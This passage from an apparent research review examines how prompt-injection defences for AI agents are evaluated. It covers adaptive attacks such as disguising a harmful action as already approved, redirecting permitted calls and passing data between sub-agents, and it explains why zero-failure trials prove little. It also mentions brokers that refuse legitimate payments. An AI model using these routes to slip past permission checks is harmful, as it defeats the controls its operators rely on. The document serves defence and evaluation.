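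Progent preserved much less useful work on a second benchmark, AgentDyn, whose tasks are more open-ended. With GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack again succeeded less often than the fixed one (12.7% against 15.2%). But the agent completed only 6.7% of ordinary tasks, compared with 46.7% without a defence. A broker that stops most of the work will also stop many attacks, so the low attack success rates are little evidence that Progent would be usable there.

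### MetaPI's more realistic tasks

AgentDojo's tasks are fairly simple. In *METAPI* (November 2026), Wang, Xiang and colleagues built injection tests from three benchmarks that other researchers had designed to measure useful work with personal apps, in customer service and on the command line. A language model revised each of the 183 resulting attacks for up to twelve rounds against a live agent.

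Wang and colleagues count something as an attack only if it goes beyond what the text's author has a right to decide. It is an attack if a merchant uses a product's name to change the customer's delivery address, but not if a company changes the amount on its own bill, because the company has the right to set that amount.

Two of the eight defences they tested, DRIFT and CaMeL, restrict the agent's actions. They did not test Progent. DRIFT reduced attack success from 50.0% to 22.9% on the personal-app tasks and from 45.9% to 18.8% in customer service. The reduced rates are several times higher than DRIFT's in AutoDojo, but they count any harmful call the agent requested, including calls that DRIFT then blocked.

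The study also gives a reason why some harmful calls got through. Before the run, DRIFT lists the expected details of each call. If a detail depends on something the agent hasn't read yet, such as a recipient's address in a file, DRIFT leaves it open and doesn't check it later. The attacker can then supply the value for a call that DRIFT expects. On the personal-app tasks, attacks that redirected a call the task needed generally succeeded more often than attacks that added a new one. This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing an attack within granted permissions.

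No attack succeeded against CaMeL on the two benchmarks where it could run, but this is weak evidence that it is secure. Wang and colleagues ran it without any security policies, so nothing checked where the details of a tool call had come from. Many of the attacks also never reached CaMeL, because they had been placed along the path another agent took and CaMeL's programs took a different one. CaMeL scored zero on the command line and 33.7% on ordinary personal-app tasks, where the undefended agent scored 82.5%.

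The attacks may also have been less adaptive than the study implies. The toolkit can revise an attack with a defence in place, but the main comparison appears to test every defence with one set of attacks developed against undefended agents. If so, the attacker had adapted to the task and the agent but not to DRIFT or CaMeL.

### LaunchSafe's test of Progent

Progent's designers had already tried attacks on the language model that revises its rules. Narisetty and colleagues at the security company LaunchSafe designed a new attack on the same model. The planted text presented the harmful action as harmless and already approved, to try to get the model to add it to the permitted calls.

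The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The same model wrote and revised Progent's rules, whereas Progent's designers had used GPT-4o for this. The tests took the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo environments and paired each task with every attacker goal in its environment. Narisetty and colleagues ran the whole study three times and averaged the results.

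| | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, office suite | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **Mean attack success** | **25.8%** | **4.2%** | **2.6%** |
| **Mean tasks completed under attack** | **45.2%** | **27.1%** | **25.8%** |

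Progent cut the standard attack's success rate to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack did no better overall. The office suite adds nothing to this comparison because the small model did not follow the injections there even without a defence. Excluding that suite raises the mean success rates to about 39% with no defence, 6% for the standard attack against Progent and 4% for the adaptive attack.

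Under the standard attack, Progent also cut task completion by more than half on Slack and almost half in the office suite, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls. An agent that completes fewer of its user's tasks may also complete fewer of the attacker's. In banking, though, completion stayed at 31.9% while attack success fell from 19.0% to 1.9%, so a less capable agent can't explain the improvement there.

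The low figure for the adaptive attack may be due more to the attack than to Progent. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that disguising the harmful action as routine also made the text less forceful, so the agent was less likely to follow it. They did not test the adaptive attack on an undefended agent, so they could not measure how persuasive it was without Progent. Ma and colleagues saw a similar trade-off with PIGuard. When they gave their attacker the filter's scores and the reasons for each failure, it wrote texts that passed the filter more easily but persuaded the agent less, and its overall success fell from 28.0% to 23.4%.

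The averages also hide a difference between the environments. Judging by the rates, the standard attack succeeded in 13 of 120 attempts on Slack and the adaptive one in five. In banking, successes rose from four in 216 attempts to eight. These counts are too small to show whether the disguise helped in banking.

The three repeats used the same tasks and attack template, so their close agreement shows that the result is repeatable but doesn't show that a different attack would fail. Narisetty and colleagues wrote their attack by hand and did not refine it automatically, so it was much weaker than the attacks that broke the twelve earlier defences. They acknowledge this and call their result a preliminary data point.

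LaunchSafe also has a commercial interest, because it builds security tools on the same approach as Progent. The paper discloses this and describes the weaknesses of its test in detail, but LaunchSafe still has less reason than an outsider to search hard for an attack that works.

### Which routes researchers have tried

The evidence on corrupting a broker's policy comes mainly from LaunchSafe's single attack and earlier tests by Progent's designers. Narisetty and colleagues report that the designers' adaptive attacks on the rule-revising model succeeded in about 0.5% to 4.2% of cases. Failed attacks by a defence's designers offer limited reassurance. Ma and colleagues recall that in 2020 researchers broke thirteen defences for image classifiers that had already undergone adaptive testing. Nobody in these studies attacked Progent using the internal workings of its models, which Narisetty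 and colleagues name as an open threat.

Even fewer tests cover attacks that stay within the permissions an agent has been granted. AgentDojo sets the attacker's goal in advance, so an attacker who finds that the broker forbids one payment can't switch to something it allows. AutoDojo changes only the wording of the attack. MetaPI's redirected calls come closer to testing such a switch, but its goals were also fixed before the agent met the defence. ScopeGate refused all 29 unauthorised calls, but this result doesn't measure protection against attacks within permissions, because a harmful call that its policy allowed would not have counted as unauthorised. Narisetty and colleagues list an attack that uses only permitted actions as their next study.

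All the adaptive tests of brokers also used a single agent. None let an attacker keep revising a hijacked sub-agent's report until the orchestrator acted on it. Such an attack would use another agent's permissions without changing any policy.

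## What simulated evaluations can and cannot guarantee about the worst case

A trial shows how a working program handled particular attacks, and researchers have tried only a few kinds of attack against brokers. A program can fail very rarely in a trial even though a better attack exists, and an attacker needs only one that works. A proof can rule out attacks that nobody has tried, but only in a system that meets its assumptions.

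### Three kinds of claim

A proof covers every input under stated assumptions. CapScope's ceiling on permissions, Dongol's theorems and FORGE's guarantee all rest on proofs of this kind.

An exhaustive check covers every case in a finite model. AgentCap, for example, lists which pairs of permissions a policy allows. Baig and colleagues analysed the code of their hotel service and established that every tool reaches the database through the one path that restricts the data. They note that this is not a machine-checked proof of the whole design. The result applies only to the code they analysed, so adding a tool requires repeating the check.

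An observed failure rate describes a sample of attacks. In CapScope's 75 trials, for example, three injected actions ran. Most published figures for brokers are observed failure rates, though some results combine two kinds of figure.

| Published result | Kind of claim | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| No CapScope sub-agent exceeds the task's ceiling | Proof | Any model output, if the assumptions hold |
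| AgentCap's list of permitted pairs | Exhaustive check | Every pair in one policy |
| Mean of 1.5 reachable actions, from Dantuluri and Sundi | Exhaustive count within a random sample | All 8,100 actions, in 2,000 sampled delegations |
| 3 of 75 injected actions ran under CapScope | Observed rate | Five tasks, one model |
| 0 of 949 attacks succeeded under AgentCap with GPT-5.4 | Observed rate | AgentDojo's cases with one fixed attack |

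### What zero failures can rule out

Suppose that every attack in a trial has the same unknown chance p of success, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no success in n attacks is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

None of the 949 attacks in AgentCap's evaluation succeeded, which puts the 95% upper bound on the success rate at about 0.3%. If the true rate were higher than that, 949 attacks would have had less than a 5% chance of producing no success. But a rate of 0.3% would still mean about three successes in every thousand attacks. Baig and colleagues point out that passing n trials limits how often attacks are likely to succeed but doesn't show that they can't.

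The bound also applies only to attacks drawn the same way as those in the trial. Ma and colleagues tested the filter PIGuard with DeepSeek-v4-Pro as the agent. None of the fixed attacks succeeded in the study's 389 cases, which gives an upper bound of about 0.8% on their success rate. When an automated attacker rewrote the planted text, it succeeded in 8.2% of cases, about ten times the bound.

Changing the agent's environment can have an even larger effect. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported no successful prompt injections in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

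Results for the same defence on the same benchmark can also differ between studies by more than chance would explain. In *SecureClaw* (2026), 24 of 629 AgentDojo attacks succeeded against Progent, or 3.8% (95% interval roughly 2.5% to 5.6%). *Kairos* reports average rates of 11.5%, 5.4% and 8.0% for Progent with three agent models, and two of these fall outside that interval. CaMeL's results varied much less, with no successful attacks in *SecureClaw* and averages between 0.0% and 0.4% in *Kairos*. The interval accounts for chance in the sample, but not for the choice of agent model or how the researchers set up the defence.

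### Three of 75, or three of 15

When a trial has some failures, an exact interval comes from the binomial distribution. If X is the number of successes in n independent runs, then

P(X ≤ x) = sum over k from 0 to x of C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. For three observed successes, the upper limit is the p that makes three or fewer successes only 2.5% likely. The lower limit is the p that makes three or more only 2.5% likely.

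Attacks against CapScope succeeded in three of 75 runs, an observed rate of 4% with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8% to 11.2%. All three came through AGENTS.md, which Bouras and colleagues used in 15 of the runs. For that surface alone, the rate is 20% and the interval is 4.3% to 48.1%.

The 4% is an average over five equally weighted surfaces, but an attacker who can choose where to plant the text will choose the weakest one. The 20% for AGENTS.md is therefore more relevant to the worst case. It may be somewhat too high, because AGENTS.md was singled out only after the results were known. If all surfaces were equally vulnerable and the runs were independent, three successes would all fall on the same surface about 3.4% of the time. The other surfaces are not clearly safe, since zero successes in 15 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 18%.

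A third calculation counts only the 34 runs in which the model proposed the injected action. The broker let the action through in three of them, or 8.8%, with an interval of 1.9% to 23.7%. This comes closer to assuming that an attacker controls the model's output, though such an attacker could also choose a different action.

### Runs that share tasks and payloads

All these intervals assume independent runs, but CapScope's weren't. Bouras and colleagues reused each task's payload on every surface, so the 75 runs tested only five payloads. If one payload was unconvincing, it weakened the test in 15 runs.

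A standard correction estimates how many independent runs would carry the same information. With groups of m runs and a correlation ρ between outcomes in the same group,

effective n = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With 15 runs for each task, the 75 runs are equivalent to 75 independent runs if ρ is 0, about 20 if ρ is 0.2, and five if ρ is 1. The value of ρ for this trial is unknown.

AgentDojo's 949 cases reuse 97 user tasks. If the outcome depended entirely on the user task, zero successful attacks would give an upper bound on the attack success rate of about 3% instead of 0.3%. All 949 cases also share the wording of the fixed attack, so they count as only one sample of how a defence handles different wordings.

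Researchers often report confidence intervals calculated as if test cases were independent. Debenedetti and colleagues reported a 47.69% attack success rate against GPT-4o in AgentDojo's first version, plus or minus 3.90 points. That margin matches the formula for 629 independent trials, but the cases repeat the same tasks and attacker goals, so the true margin is probably wider.

More recent studies account better for repeated attacks on the same task. *GRAD* (2026) warns that several attacks on one user task do not count as independent tasks. *Render Before Reading* (2026) tested seven attack templates on each of 130 pairs of a user task and an attacker goal, and counted a pair as broken if any template succeeded. If no pair is broken, the upper bound is 2.3% of pairs. Treating the 910 trials as independent would have given a bound of 0.3%.

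### Zeros with little to block

An attack success rate of zero is weak evidence that a broker works if the model would have ignored the attacks anyway. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a broker on 20 banking cases with each of two current models, and no attack succeeded with or without the broker. The broker reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100% to 80%, because it refused a legitimate first payment to a new payee. In *GRAD*'s tests of an undefended agent, only one of 70 attacks succeeded, even though the researchers had verified that every payload reached the agent.

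The same problem can make a checker's error rate impossible to measure. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) had Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code each repeat 128 tasks with a clear statement of what the task covered. None of the agents proposed an out-of-scope action, so the share of such actions that the checker missed is undefined (zero divided by zero), as the paper acknowledges.

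An agent can also appear secure because it doesn't act. In *Render Before Reading*, no attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded under the default prompt, but the agent often put off financial actions when details were missing. To reduce these delays, the researchers then told the agent that it had enough information to act. Narisetty and colleagues investigated why no attacks succeeded against undefended agents in their office suite. In a typical run, the agent read the injection but only answered the user's question about appointments, although it could achieve three of the six attacker goals when asked directly.

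### What repeated attempts add

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

For small p, this is roughly kp for the first few attempts, so ten attempts are almost ten times as dangerous as one. The figures published for Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025 show both how the risk grows and where the formula stops working. They come from a test by the security firm Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes the test as a general benchmark, but Narisetty and colleagues place it in coding environments.

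| Attempts | Formula with p = 4.7% | Published figure | If 63% of targets have p = 7.5% and the rest are immune |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% | 34.1% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% | 63.0% |

The formula predicts near-certain success after a hundred attempts, but more than a third of the targets withstood them all. One explanation is that some targets are much easier to attack than others, so the easy ones are compromised early and later attempts go mostly to the hard ones. The last column shows that even a crude split into vulnerable and immune targets fits all three figures. Other splits would also fit, including some in which the remaining targets are eventually compromised, so the figures don't show that 37% of targets are safe.

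Newer models are far more resistant. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, states that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation in the card. These tests may have used different attacks from the Opus 4.5 test, so the figures don't measure the improvement exactly.

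An attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts corresponds to about 0.13% per attempt. If every target had those odds, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts would succeed is about 12.6%. If targets differ but each has fixed odds, that chance would be lower. An attacker who learns from each failure could do better. Opus 5 had no failures in 129 browser scenarios, which gives an upper bound of 2.3% on its failure rate in scenarios like those.

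If a broker's fixed rules forbid a payment, the thousandth identical request fails just as the first did. Repeated attempts help an attacker only where something varies, such as the permissions that a language model drafts or the tasks that an orchestrator delegates. CapScope's AGENTS.md failures came through such a route. At the observed rate of 20%, ten independent attempts would give an attacker an 89% chance of at least one success. At 4.3%, the bottom of the interval, the chance would be 36%.

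### 200,000 forged tokens

Dantuluri and Sundi's broker rejected all 200,000 forged tokens, so the rule above gives an upper bound on the acceptance rate of 3 in 200,000, or about one in 67,000. That would be a very weak guarantee for a signature, because a computer can make 67,000 guesses very quickly.

If the broker had used a signature of only 24 bits, which has about 17 million possible values, the test would still have found no valid forgery almost 99% of the time. But an attacker who could submit guesses as fast as the broker can process them, about 390,000 a second, would on average find a valid signature in under a minute.

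Random guessing would also miss attacks that exploit a predictable key or a mathematical weakness. Experts trust HMAC, the function that signs the tokens, because proofs relate its security to that of the underlying hash function and because they have long tried and failed to break it. Its security also depends on the key being long and secret. Dantuluri and Sundi therefore assume that the attacker can't break the cryptography.

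### From simulated actions to real ones

A simulated action does only what the simulation's designers programmed, whereas a real test command can run whatever code a project contains. Payments can also go wrong in ways a simple simulation leaves out. For example, a bank might complete a transfer but lose the confirmation, and the agent might then send the money again.

Real systems also have more routes to the same effect than benchmarks do. An agent that may not send email might leak the same data through a web request, a browser, a shell command or another agent. Some agents in the hotel trials by Baig and colleagues found an alternative route like this. A benchmark has only a short list of tools, so checking them all doesn't show that a broker would cover every route in a company's network.

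Policies in simulations are often better than those in deployments, where a person or a model has to predict which permissions each task needs. In *DelegateGuard*'s tests, one unnecessary web address in the initial grant let most attacks through.

Benchmarks also rarely measure the harm an agent can do within its granted permissions, because they fix the attacker's goal in advance. An attack may not need a tool call. Narisetty and colleagues point out that a poisoned document can lead an agent to write a misleading summary, which a person then acts on. In that case the broker has no action to refuse, and the simulation does not include the person's decision.

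With several agents, separate counts can miss harms that need a combination of actions. Suppose a harm requires every action in a set H. No single sub-agent can cause it if H is not contained in any one R(s), the set of actions that sub-agent s can reach. But a group that can exchange messages may be able to cause it if

H ⊆ R(s₁) ∪ R(s₂) ∪ … ∪ R(sₙ).

For example, one sub-agent might be allowed only to read confidential contracts and another only to post to a public website. Neither can publish a contract alone, but the second can if the first includes the contract's text in its report and the orchestrator passes that text on. Each sub-agent has one permission, so the average number of reachable actions would be 1, which doesn't account for this leak.

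### When context gets lost between controls

Controls that each work correctly alone can also fail together. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a gateway that approves a payment to a merchant listed under a short name. An adapter then replaces the name with a bank account number. An attacker who has compromised the adapter can insert a different account. The adapter's signature is genuine, the tool is still the approved payment tool, and a permit issued after the replacement matches the attacker's account. Every check passes because none compares the account with the merchant the gateway approved.

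They also prove a general version of the problem. Suppose a later check depends on one field, such as the source of an account number, and an earlier component drops that field. Two requests that differ only in that field then look identical to the check, even if it should allow one and refuse the other. The check must refuse both, recover the missing field from a trustworthy record, or risk allowing the wrong one.

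In the Continuity system, each component signs a record of what it received, passed on and changed. A change needs independent evidence, such as a signed directory entry that links the merchant to the account. Immediately before the payment, a final check confirms that the permission is still valid, hasn't already been used and covers this exact action.

Zheng and Yang prove that, under seven conditions, every protected action traces back to a valid authorization, even if the attacker controls the model. Authority must start from an authenticated source and may grow only through a separately authenticated grant. Each component must receive the guarantees it relies on and must justify every change it makes. The final permit must match the action exactly and be current, and no route may bypass the final check.

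The simulation covers 32 kinds of fault in four settings, one of which is delegation between agents. It runs 20 variants of each combination, for a total of 2,560 attacks. It uses no language model, because each attack starts with the harmful proposal already made. Continuity allowed none of the attacks. A simpler system, which combined a gateway with a final permit but didn't verify the step between them, allowed 65.6%.

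Applying the rule of three to zero failures would give an upper bound of 0.12% on the failure rate. Zheng and Yang decline to calculate this bound because the variants share a fixed design and are not a sample of real attacks. The other results support their decision. The simpler system failed in 84 of the 128 combinations of fault and setting, or 65.6%, so the 20 variants of each combination evidently all had the same result. A different list of faults would have produced a different percentage. Zheng and Yang built the simpler system themselves for comparison, so 65.6% is not the failure rate of any existing product.

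They then switched off one safeguard at a time. Allowing a route around the final check reopened 24 of the 128 combinations. Switching off the rule against growing authority reopened none, because other checks caught the same faults. They caution that this doesn't make the rule unnecessary.

Continuity preserves a decision even when the decision is wrong. If a trusted component misreads the amount on an invoice, the wrong amount reaches the bank with a complete set of valid records. The proof also covers only the abstract design, not the 1,523 lines of Python that implement its core. Zheng and Yang co-founded the company ZAST.AI, but they have released the code, so others can test it.

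### What simulation does well

A single failure disproves a claim that something can never happen, so simulation is a good way to find mistakes. For example, an early version of ScopeGate accepted a payment whose amount was "not a number". A proof about the rules would not have caught this error, because the rule was correct but the code's comparison was wrong.

Baig and colleagues found a similar defect while developing their hotel service. The software read the hotel's number from the user's login credential using a pattern that accepted digits from any script. A group name written with Arabic-Indic digits therefore gave access to the same hotel as one written with ordinary digits, although an administrator would have thought they were different groups. Their design assumes that the service reads credentials correctly, and tests with unusual inputs can check that assumption.

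Testing can also reveal that a proof needs another condition. In an early version of Continuity, a component could sign the first record in a chain itself and claim any authority. Authority never grew later in the chain, but it could already be too broad at the start. The current version requires a separate signed grant, and Zheng and Yang's tests include chains with invalid first records.

Simulation is also better at comparing designs than at estimating how often a design will fail in use. When every design faces the same cases, an unrealistic benchmark affects them all, though not always equally. In *SecureClaw*'s comparison, no attack succeeded against CaMeL and four of 629 succeeded against SecureClaw. If the two were equally secure, all four successful attacks would be against SecureClaw about one time in 16 by chance, so the difference in security is uncertain. SecureClaw's advantage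 in useful work is much clearer, since agents completed 59 of 97 ordinary tasks under SecureClaw and 29 under CaMeL.

*CT0* (2026) shows why guards should be compared on both attack success and task completion. In a simulated trial, a guard that matched fixed text patterns stopped all 64 attacks, but it also cut the number of user tasks that agents completed while under attack from 42 to 18. A guard based on a language model let two attacks through, but agents using it completed 22 of 32 ordinary tasks, compared with 23 without any guard. Attack success alone would favour the first guard, although two successes in 64 are too few to establish that the second is less secure.

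Averages are also more informative about lost work than about attacks. Most users, unlike attackers, aren't looking for the cases a broker handles worst, so a completion rate over typical tasks is a reasonable guide to what they will experience, provided those tasks resemble their own. A company that often pays new suppliers would lose more work under *aiAuthZ*'s list of known payees than one that pays the same few every month.
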